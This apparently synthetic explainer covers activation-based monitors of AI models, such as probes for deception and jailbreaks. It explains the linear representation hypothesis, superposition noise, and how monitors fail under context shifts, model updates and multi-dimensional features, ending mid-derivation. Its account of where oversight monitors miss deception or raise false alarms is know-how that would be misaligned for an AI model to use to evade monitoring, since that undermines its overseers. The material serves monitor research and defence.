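# Feature monitoring in neural network activations: which features are represented in parallel

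## Features, directions and two meanings of "in parallel"

Feature monitoring is the practice of reading a neural network's internal state while it runs to detect something that its output may not show. The network is usually a large language model, and the targets include deception, refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that such a monitor reuses computation the model already performs and can raise an alarm before the model completes a harmful action.

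Most such monitors make the geometric assumption that a concept changes the network's activations in the same way wherever it comes up. If this holds for deception, a detector built on business emails also covers deception in a card game. Otherwise, it may miss the card game entirely, and its builders won't be able to tell from its good results on emails.

### The vectors that a monitor reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer and token position, the network holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. Most current language models are transformers, where monitors usually read the residual stream, a running vector for each token. This vector starts as an embedding, a learned vector that depends only on the token itself. Each layer in turn reads the running vector, computes an output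 from it and adds that output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. The residual stream has hundreds of entries per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so a monitor placed late in the network can pick up information that an early layer wrote. An individual entry in the stream need not mean anything by itself, because one could rotate the whole space and the model's weights to match without changing the model's behavior. A monitor therefore has to look for directions, which are particular weighted combinations of all the entries.

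Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward block works on every token's vector separately. An attention block moves information between tokens, and it consists of several attention heads that work independently and add their results to the stream. If we leave out normalisation and the encoding of word order, as most introductions do, one head adds the following at token i:

> output at token i = O · Σ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ (summed over all tokens j up to and including i)
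>
> where aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ( Q xᵢ · K xⱼ / √d )

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at token j, O, V, Q and K are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors Q xᵢ and K xⱼ. The head forms a query, Q xᵢ, from the current token and a key, K xⱼ, from each token it can read. The dot product of query and key gives each of those tokens a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head also forms a value, V xⱼ, from each of those tokens, averages the values using the weights, and maps the average back into the stream with O. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", a head at "it" might put most of its weight on "trophy" and copy information about the trophy into the stream at "it".

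Elhage and colleagues stress that which token an attention head reads is separable from what information it then moves. This matters for monitoring because each attention weight depends on vectors at more than one position, while a typical monitor processes one vector at a time.

### Features and concept directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the activations encode, such as the text being in French, the code having a bug or the user being angry. Researchers use the term loosely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to define satisfactorily and offered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use it for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model.

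Whether researchers find a feature can depend on how they define it. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead predicted whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, which showed that the model did encode the board, but not by colour.

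The notion of a concept direction goes back to word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman". One fixed step seems to turn male words into female ones. (Seems, because the arithmetic was less general than its fame suggests: Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, got 75% on one set of analogy puzzles and under 30% on a larger set.) Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, give an exact definition. Take two inputs that differ in one concept and agree in everything else, a so-called counterfactual pair. The concept has a direction v if, for every such pair,

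> activation after the change − activation before the change = α v

where the number α may vary from pair to pair but the vector v may not.

Real activations never satisfy this exactly, so researchers measure how closely two shifts align. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the shifts point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposed. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55 between shifts of the same concept in trained image models, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 between shifts of different concepts. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so a value like 0.5 is far above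 chance. But it is also far below 1, and a monitor that measures activations along the direction of one shift would register only half the length of the other.

### Parallel concepts and simultaneous features

Saying that a network represents features "in parallel" can mean two things. It can mean that changes in a concept point the same way in activation space across contexts. It can also mean that many features are active at once. For example, a single sentence can be French, angry and about tax, and one activation vector has to represent all three. It helps to call a concept *parallel* when its direction holds across contexts, and to call features *simultaneous* when they are active in the same vector.

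If a representation is linear, features that are active at the same time add together. In Elhage, Hume and colleagues' account, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later relaxed this account by allowing a single feature to spread over several dimensions, though features should still add up and scale with intensity. This changes little for a monitor that looks for one property fixed in advance, because that property still corresponds to a direction.

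Neither property guarantees the other. A network could use one direction for deception in every context and still pack dozens of other features into the same vector. It could also keep all its features separate within each context but use a different direction for deception in each.

A monitor needs parallel concepts to work in contexts that its builders never sampled. It also needs limited interference from simultaneous features, because it reads their sum, and any feature whose direction overlaps with the monitored one will affect the reading. Some interference is likely because networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, in directions that are only nearly orthogonal (known as superposition).

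### A monitor in two dimensions

The simplest monitor consists of a direction w and a threshold T. It computes the dot product w · x by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds T.

Suppose that activation vectors have two entries. In context A, the activation is (0, 0) when the concept is absent and (1, 0) when it is present. The builder takes the difference as the direction, w = (1, 0), and sets the threshold halfway, at 0.5. The monitor then runs in context B, where the activation without the concept is (0, 2). Whether it succeeds depends on how the concept shifts the activation in B.

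| Shift in B | Cosine with the shift in A | Activation in B with the concept | Score without → with the concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 → 1 | alarm |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 3) | 0 → 0 | miss |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 2.8) | 0 → 0.6 | alarm, barely |
| (0.3, 0) | 1 | (0.3, 2) | 0 → 0.3 | miss |

With a shift of (1, 0), the monitor works as well in B as in A. With a shift of (0, 1), the concept moves the vector just as far in B as in A, but at right angles to the only direction the monitor measures, so the monitor misses it. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity, meaning that the concept has a consistent direction within each context but not across contexts.

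The row with the shift (0.3, 0) shows that the size of a shift matters as well as its direction. The formal definition doesn't restrict α, so a concept can be parallel and still move the activation too little to cross the threshold. Strictly read, the definition also allows a negative α, in which case the concept would lower the score.

A single linear monitor may still work in both contexts even if the one built from A fails in B. For example, if the shift in B is (0, 1) and the builder has examples from both contexts, the direction (3, 1) gives scores of 0 and 2 without the concept and 3 and 3 with it, so a threshold of 2.5 classifies every example correctly. Sonthalia and colleagues make the general point that a concept's classes can be linearly separable even when the concept has no consistent direction. However, building this monitor required examples from B, which the builder of a monitor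 for rare or unforeseen behaviour often won't have.

The same example can illustrate leakage. Suppose the concept is absent in context A, but an unrelated feature is active whose direction is (0.1, 0.995), nearly orthogonal to w. At an activity of 6, this feature adds 0.6 to the score, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

### Where the direction comes from

In a real network, researchers don't know the direction beforehand and have to estimate it. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect one labelled concept, and its learned weights serve as w. According to the short history in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information could be read linearly from a frozen model, and later used them as safety monitors. A working probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model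 uses it, a distinction Lee and colleagues insist on.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then try to work out what each entry, or latent, stands for by looking at when it becomes active.

Both tools look for something that a person can name, either before or after training. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for anomalies, which are departures from the model's normal way of working, whatever the cause. It tries to flag outputs that the model produces by a different internal process than it uses on trusted data, meaning examples on which people know it behaves normally.

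### Ranking well and raising the right alarms

Researchers most often grade a monitor by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen target case, such as an anomaly, scores above a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The false positive rate, by contrast, is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm at one particular threshold.

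Suppose two anomalies score 9 and 6, and five normal cases score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The anomaly scores higher in nine of the ten possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal case, so the AUROC is 0.9. A threshold of 5.5 flags both anomalies and one of the five normal cases, a false positive rate of 20%. Adding 3 to every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but three of the five normal cases now lie above 5.5, so the false positive rate rises to 60%.

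A change of context can make a monitor raise false alarms even when the concept is perfectly parallel. If the activation without the concept in context B were (2, 2) rather than (0, 2), the monitor from context A would give a score of 2 without the concept and 3 with it, so it would raise an alarm in both cases.

It also happens in real models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model while keeping the same probes and thresholds. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

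A monitor with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate at the false positive rates a working system can tolerate. In one of Gao's tests, on recognising high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with the visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64.2% of the targets at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. In another, on an AI agent that reads planted malicious instructions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance and therefore labels the second test as insufficiently supported, but the shortfall of two cases is unlikely to explain why the monitor caught none.

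The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If a monitor makes n independent checks on a harmless task, each with probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 40% for p = 5% and n = 10. The checks are rarely independent in practice, and without that assumption the probability could be anywhere from 5% to 50% under Gao's bounds. A monitor makes far more than ten checks if it reads one direction at every token of a long text, or thousands of directions at a single token.

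## Theory: when a concept has one direction, and how many features fit at once

Researchers usually call the assumption behind single-direction monitors the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but no finding can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the failing feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of such hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

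To monitor a particular concept, we need to know when all changes in it point the same way. The exact results on this concern the end of the network, where the model turns its last activation vector into probabilities for the next token.

### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from this last step. Write λ(x) for the final activation vector after a text x, and γ(y) for the output vector that the model has learned for each token y. The probability of y as the next token is then

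> P(y | x) = exp( λ(x) · γ(y) ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

In their account, a concept is anything one can change in the output without changing anything else. Male→female gives counterfactual pairs such as man/woman and king/queen, and English→French gives king/roi. A concept W, such as male→female, has a linear representation if the differences between its pairs, such as γ(woman) − γ(man) and γ(queen) − γ(king), are all positive multiples of one vector, γ_W, and so all point in the same direction.

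If this condition holds, a linear probe follows immediately. In the ratio of two probabilities, Z(x) cancels:

> log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x) · ( γ(queen) − γ(king) ) = α λ(x) · γ_W

The number α may differ between king/queen and man/woman, but the direction is the same, so λ(x) · γ_W measures how strongly the model favours the female word in either pair. A trained probe can differ from this ideal direction. For example, if the French texts in its training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly detect men, whereas the English→French vector would not include that correlation.

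Park and colleagues give a matching definition for contexts. Changing "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England," should change only the odds of male and female words. If the differences between the activation vectors of all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector λ_W, then adding λ_W to an activation vector raises the odds of the female word and leaves the odds of unrelated concepts unchanged. A concept therefore has two directions, γ_W for reading it and λ_W for changing it, which may differ.

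### The causal inner product

The two directions are hard to compare because ordinary angles have no fixed meaning. The output depends only on the dot products λ(x) · γ(y), so multiplying all token vectors by an invertible matrix A and all context vectors by the inverse of its transpose leaves every probability unchanged. This keeps parallel vectors parallel but can change other angles. For example, the token differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if A stretches the first axis threefold, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

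Park and colleagues choose among these equivalent geometries by requiring concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable, to be orthogonal. English→French and male→female are causally separable because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't be in both French and Russian. A causal inner product is an inner product (a generalised dot product) that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Under it, the direction for reading a concept is also the direction for changing it.

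To estimate one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries almost no information about a causally separable one. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

> ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the model's token vectors. In effect, the formula rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and then takes the ordinary dot product. The assumption doesn't single out this formula, however. It leaves d free parameters in a space of d dimensions, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest setting without a principle that favours it.

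### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, of which 22 came from a standard set of analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one was common versus rare synonyms. The number of pairs per concept ranged from four (pronoun→possessive) to 63 (noun→plural). For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from its other pairs, then projected the difference between the left-out pair's word vectors onto that direction. As a baseline, they projected the differences for 100,000 random word pairs.

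For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs aligned with the estimated direction much more closely than random pairs did. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as bus/seats. The alignment was only approximate, and the choice of words probably accounts for some of the scatter. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so it had to be excluded, and the French word "est" shares its token with the beginning of "estuary".

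The directions also worked for probing and steering. The French→Spanish vector, estimated from word pairs alone, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male→female vector did not. LLaMA-2's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding enough of the male→female direction changed it to "queen". Across 15 such prompts, adding this direction left the odds of "king" versus "King" roughly constant.

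Their evidence for orthogonality is weaker. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, as the theory predicts for causally separable concepts. But Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions, and that the rescaling itself can make random vectors nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong forum post, also objects that the reported orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. These objections don't undermine the alignment result, because left-out pairs are less likely to align by chance if random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Alignment also matters more than orthogonality for a monitor.

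A bigger limitation is the reliance on single-token pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness corresponds to no particular pair of tokens, and that one pair can reflect several concepts. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, partly removed this restriction by extending the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. The extended theory still doesn't cover concepts that don't show in the choice of a word.

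### Parallel differences mean proportional odds

What does it say about a model's behaviour if two differences are parallel? Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give an exact answer. They write f(s) for the final activation vector after a text s and g(y) for the output vector of token y, so that the model is the same as above:

> p(y | s) = exp( f(s) · g(y) ) / Z(s)

Here, two vectors u and v are parallel in a subspace if their projections onto it are non-zero multiples of each other, that is, P u = β P v for some β ≠ 0, where P is the projection. Their components outside the subspace can be anything. The relevant subspace, N, is the part of the space of token differences that can affect the output. It excludes any component orthogonal to the activation vectors of all possible texts.

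Take the pairs easy/easiest and lucky/luckiest. Since Z(s) cancels again,

> log [ p(easiest | s) / p(easy | s) ] = f(s) · ( g(easiest) − g(easy) )
>
> log [ p(luckiest | s) / p(lucky | s) ] = f(s) · ( g(luckiest) − g(lucky) )

If the two differences are parallel in N, the first equals β times the second, except possibly in ways that have no effect for any f(s). The first log ratio is therefore β times the second for every text s.

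The converse also holds. Suppose the first log ratio is β times the second for every text. Subtracting gives

> f(s) · [ ( g(easiest) − g(easy) ) − β ( g(luckiest) − g(lucky) ) ] = 0 for every s

so the vector in square brackets is orthogonal to every activation vector the model can produce at this point. It has no component in N, which means that the two differences are parallel there. Parallel differences and proportional log ratios are thus the same property, one seen in the geometry and the other in the output.

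With β = 2, for example, "easiest" must be nine times as likely as "easy" wherever "luckiest" is three times as likely as "lucky". This is demanding because it has to hold in every context. After "take it", a good model should assign "easy" a much higher probability than "easiest". Exact parallelism would require the model to also give "lucky" a higher probability than "luckiest", by a corresponding ratio, even though neither word fits there and ordinary English usage provides little reason for it. We should therefore expect exact parallelism to be rare and approximate parallelism to be normal, as in the test on LLaMA-2.

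### All models or none

Two models can give identical output probabilities even if their internal vectors differ, including in their number of dimensions. Marconato and colleagues ask which linear properties such models must share. They first prove that two models have the same output distribution exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts of their vectors that affect the output. The rest of the vectors can differ arbitrarily.

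Their main result concerns questions about a text. Let s be a text and q the question "Is the text written in English?" The model represents q linearly if there are a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector a such that, for every s,

> f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a

at least in the part of the space that separates the possible answers. The log ratio of "yes" to "no" after the question is then ( g(yes) − g(no) ) · ( A f(s) + a ), which is a linear function of f(s) plus a constant. A linear probe can therefore read the model's answer from the text's own activation vector, before anyone asks the question.

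An invertible linear map turns a relation of this form into another of the same form. So if the relation involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the output, either all models with the same output distribution represent the question linearly or none do. Differences that are parallel in the subspace N of one model also correspond to differences that are parallel in the matching subspace of another, but differences that are parallel in the first model's full space may not be parallel in the second's.

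The theorem guarantees that an equivalent model will also have a direction for the concept, but that direction is usually different, so the old monitor's weights won't fit it. The theorem requires the two models to have identical output distributions and the same vocabulary, and separately trained models come close to this at best.

The theorem also doesn't explain why plots of word vectors often show parallel differences in the full space, where it doesn't guarantee them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions, the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent models over others.

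### From the last layer to the middle of the network

All of these results concern the final activation vector and the tokens the model can produce from it. A monitor for deception typically reads a middle layer and is meant to detect something that no single next token expresses. Park and colleagues explicitly leave middle layers aside, and the softmax argument doesn't apply to them, because many non-linear steps separate a middle layer from the output.

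The result of Marconato and colleagues would not cover deception even if one appended "Is the speaker lying?" to the text, because the result would concern the model's answer, and a deceptive model could answer falsely.

In experiments, however, concepts appear most linear in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues describe a study of refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three other concepts in a 28-layer model, in which linear probes and steering worked best at layer 15. They also note that most of the known non-linear representations come from the last layer, where theory predicts linearity most clearly. Why theory and experiment differ is an open problem. A partial clue is that a linear map from subject to object tends to exist when the two often occur together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do, and to be missing for rarer combinations such as companies and their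 chief executives. If the same applied to other concepts, rare behaviours would be the least likely to have a single direction that a monitor could use, though nobody has shown that frequency is the cause.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend stating the model, layer, feature and data with any claim of linearity. Theory alone can't show that a middle layer has a deception direction, so builders have to check by measurement.

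### How simultaneous features disturb a reading

Even a monitor for a perfectly parallel concept picks up interference from other features active at the same time. Superposition makes this hard to avoid, because a space of d dimensions fits only d orthogonal directions but vastly more nearly orthogonal ones.

The size of the resulting disturbance follows from a short calculation. Suppose the monitor reads a unit direction w, and k other features are active with strength 1 in random unit directions a₁, …, a_k. The score is

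> w · x = (strength of the monitored concept) + w · a₁ + … + w · a_k

Choose the coordinates so that w is the first axis. Each overlap w · aⱼ is then the first entry of a random unit vector. Its average is zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so the average square of each is 1/d. The variances of independent overlaps add up to k/d, which gives a standard deviation of

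> √(k/d)

For large k, the total is approximately normally distributed. The numbers below use d = 4,096 and a threshold of 0.5, halfway between an absent concept (0) and a present one (1).

| Other active features | Standard deviation of the noise | False alarm rate per reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

The same rates apply to misses, where a concept is present but the monitor does not detect it. A rate of 0.07% means an average of 0.7 false alarms in a text of 1,000 tokens.

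In the formula, noise depends on how many features are active at the same time, not on how many the network can store. Increasing the width reduces noise slowly, since halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

With 1,000 active features, the AUROC would still be about 0.92. But to keep false alarms to 1%, the builder would have to raise the threshold to about 1.15, which is above the average score when the concept is present. The monitor would then catch only about 38% of cases.

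Real features don't have random directions or equal strengths. Training may push the directions of features that often occur together further apart, which would reduce the noise. Related features may also overlap much more than random ones, and if they tend to occur together, their contributions add up instead of cancelling. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical random overlap is about 0.016. A hundred overlaps of that size give the noise of 0.16 in the table if their signs are mixed, but 1.6 if they all have the same sign. That is enough to trigger the alarm when the concept is absent or, if the sign is negative, to hide a concept that is present.

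### How many features fit

Recent work on capacity centers on this difference between typical and worst cases. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often merge. Linear representation means that features add up in the activation vector, each along its own direction. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's strength from that sum. Garg et al. ask how many dimensions a network needs to store m features if at most k are active at once and each reading must be correct to within ε for every possible combination of active features.

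If the decoder can be non-linear, a constant multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder picks the combination of feature strengths with the smallest total activity among those that would produce the observed vector.

Linear probes need more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary, again up to factors that depend on ε. The k² comes from the worst case, where all k overlaps have the same sign, so each must stay below ε/k. Among m random directions, the largest overlap is around √(log m / d), and keeping it below ε/k requires d to be around k² log m / ε².

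The proof of the lower bound uses the matrix of how strongly each of the m probes responds to each of the m features. In d dimensions, this matrix has rank at most d. A low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries off the diagonal, and the same holds for every large subset of the features. Many pairs must therefore interfere, and some probe must receive enough interference of the same sign to give a wrong reading.

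The number of dimensions a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored features, so it can store exponentially many features and still make each one readable by a linear probe. The number of active features has a much larger effect. Going from 10 to 100 active features raises the number of dimensions needed roughly tenfold for non-linear decoding and, ignoring logarithms, a hundredfold for linear probes. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound for linear probes to those that only classify a feature as present or absent, so applying a threshold to the probe's output doesn't avoid it.

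These bounds apply to a network that keeps all its features readable on all inputs. A network could instead give one important concept a direction orthogonal to everything else, and a monitor for that concept would then have no interference. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present, since a non-linear decoder might recover it. But the compressed-sensing decoder needs the directions of all the features, which the builder of a monitor doesn't have.

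Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the network represents it. Suppose the network represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. A monitor that uses the cat direction gets a reading of 0.6 from happy text, even if the text doesn't mention cats. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", because it is orthogonal to the happy direction. Training can produce such a probe if the training data include happy texts with and without cats. This correction isn't possible for every feature when there are more features than dimensions.

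### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features seem to need more than the single direction and strength described so far. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Other researchers found spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and for the elements of the periodic table.

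Lee and colleagues count these findings as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. They may not be counterexamples under Anthropic's looser July 2024 definition, because a circle of days in its own plane can still add to the other features and grow with its intensity. Under either definition, a monitor that uses a single direction captures only part of the circle.

Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and the monitor's direction points at Monday. Its score for each day is the cosine of the angle between that day and Monday:

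| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

The monitor can still detect Monday with a threshold of 0.81, but it has lost most of its margin. With 100 other features active, it would raise a false alarm on about 11% of Tuesdays and Sundays, compared with 0.07% for a feature that has its own direction. It can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Since a straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, a single direction and threshold can only pick out days that are next to each other, such as Saturday and Sunday, and not a set like Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

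The steps for "one day later" aren't parallel here either. The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday have a cosine of −0.90, so they point in nearly opposite directions. A monitor built from the first step would register the second as a step backward.

If deception had this kind of structure, with different forms at different angles in one plane, a monitor built from one form would miss any form at right angles to it. A monitor that measured the length of the activation's projection onto the whole plane would respond equally to all forms, but it would also pick up noise from two dimensions. With 100 other active features and a threshold of 0.5, its false alarm rate would be about 0.6% per reading, compared with 0.07% for the monitor built from one form. Finding the plane would also require examples of more than one form of deception.

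## Measurements of whether a concept keeps its direction

Researchers can't settle from theory whether a concept keeps its direction in the middle layers, so they collect pairs of inputs from different contexts and compare the shifts in activations. Image models are a good place to start because one concept can look completely different from picture to picture. The number three, for example, can be a handwritten digit, three raised fingers or three spheres on a table. Sonthalia and colleagues compared such shifts in 46 vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector) for ten concepts, including numbers, age, and whether a place is clean or dirty.

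### Direction consistency

They call a group of similar-looking images, such as the handwritten digits, a regime. Real images rarely form exact counterfactual pairs. For example, a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width. Within each regime, they therefore match every 2 with a 3 so that the total distance between matched vectors is as small as possible, assuming that images with nearby vectors are alike in most other respects. Each matched pair k gives a shift Δₖ, the vector of the 3 minus the vector of the 2.

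Direction consistency within a regime S is the average cosine between each shift and the mean of the others:

> DC(S) = average over k of cos( Δₖ , mean of all Δⱼ in S with j ≠ k )

Without the condition j ≠ k, the formula would compare each shift partly with itself. Across regimes, the direction comes from S and the shifts come from another regime S′:

> DC(S, S′) = average over t of cos( Δ′ₜ , mean of all Δⱼ in S )

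Suppose the shifts in S are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and those in S′ are (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1). The consistency is 0.92 within each regime but 0 between the two.

As a random baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues replaced the shifts under test with differences between random pairs of images from all of a concept's regimes. Such pairs have no change in common, so the baseline is close to zero. With m regimes there are m² values to test, and a value counts as significant if it exceeds the baseline at p < 0.05/m² (a one-sided Welch t-test, with the threshold lowered to allow for the number of tests). The fragmentation score is the share of cross-regime values that fail:

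> fragmentation = (number of pairs S ≠ S′ with p ≥ 0.05/m²) / ( m(m − 1) )

A score of 0 means that every regime's direction carries over detectably to every other regime, and 1 means that none does.

### Fragmented linearity in image models

The table gives the share of significant values across all 46 models.

| Concept | Within a regime | Across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| dog → horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
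| young → old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| foggy → sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| ancient → modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| bright → dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| ripe → unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| two → three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| cooked → raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All tests | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The gap between the two columns reflects fragmented linearity. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that dogs and ages do not show it because their visual cues stay the same. A horse has the same outline in a photo and a sketch, and wrinkles look alike on faces and hands, but a wet street and a wet dog look little alike.

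The first column is weaker evidence than it appears, because any average difference between the two classes within a regime, even an accidental one from how the photos were collected, will beat a baseline of random pairs. The second column depends on the amount of data. Most of the attributes had only 30 images per class and regime, compared with 100 for numbers and about 151 for animals, and the threshold is stricter for concepts with more regimes. Some of the failures may therefore be real alignments that were too small for the test to detect. The overall 52.2% gives more weight to concepts with many regimes, while the unweighted average of the ten concepts is about 67%.

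For a monitor, the size of the alignment matters more than its significance. For the change from two to three, Sonthalia and colleagues report these values in five models:

| Model and training | Within regimes | Significant cross-regime pairs | Their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (labelled images) | 0.45–0.59 | 4 of 12 | 0.03–0.05 |
| MAE (filling in hidden parts of images) | 0.52–0.67 | 2 of 12 | 0.30–0.34 |
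| DINOv3 (images without labels) | 0.47–0.61 | 6 of 12 | 0.08–0.12 |
| CLIP (matching images to captions) | 0.51–0.74 | 12 of 12 | 0.08–0.29 |
| SigLIP (matching images to captions) | 0.65–0.86 | 12 of 12 | 0.17–0.54 |

CLIP has a fragmentation score of 0, but its cross-regime values average 0.19. A monitor built from one kind of picture would therefore register about a fifth of the length of a typical shift in another kind.

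Part of this gap comes from scatter, since individual shifts don't all point the same way even within a regime. In CLIP, the direction from dot patterns has a consistency of 0.29 with the shifts for spheres, while the spheres' own direction has 0.72. If the scatter is unrelated to the dots' direction, the two average directions have a cosine of roughly 0.29/0.72, or 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.7 for SigLIP and 0.1 for the supervised model.

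Captions may help because they use the word "three" for both digits and fingers, which nothing in the pixels links. But the ranking of models depends on the concept. For clean → dirty, MAE had cross-regime values of about 0.6 between kitchens and rooms, compared with 0.19 to 0.25 for CLIP.

Models whose directions were more consistent within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions across regimes. The rank correlation between the two was positive for all ten concepts, from 0.38 to 0.89, although Sonthalia and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other. They also used the direction from one regime to classify images in another, and accuracy rose with cross-regime consistency. They set the threshold using the average of ten images from the new regime, five from each class. This removes any offset between the regimes, but someone monitoring for deception in an unfamiliar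 context won't have five known examples of it.

### Languages as concepts

Text has an advantage over images for measuring this because the same words name a concept in many contexts. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the word-pair method of Park and colleagues to 28 contrasts between eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, in three open models with four to eight billion parameters.

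Differences between random words averaged near zero when projected onto the estimated directions, while most held-out translation pairs projected clearly in the expected direction. Pairs from closely related languages, such as Dutch and Swedish, gave weaker but still non-random results.

A constant step between two languages would also help monitors for other concepts. Write the French words' vectors as the English ones plus some amount of a language direction v, so that roi − king = α v and reine − queen = β v. Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

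> reine − roi = (queen − king) + (β − α) v

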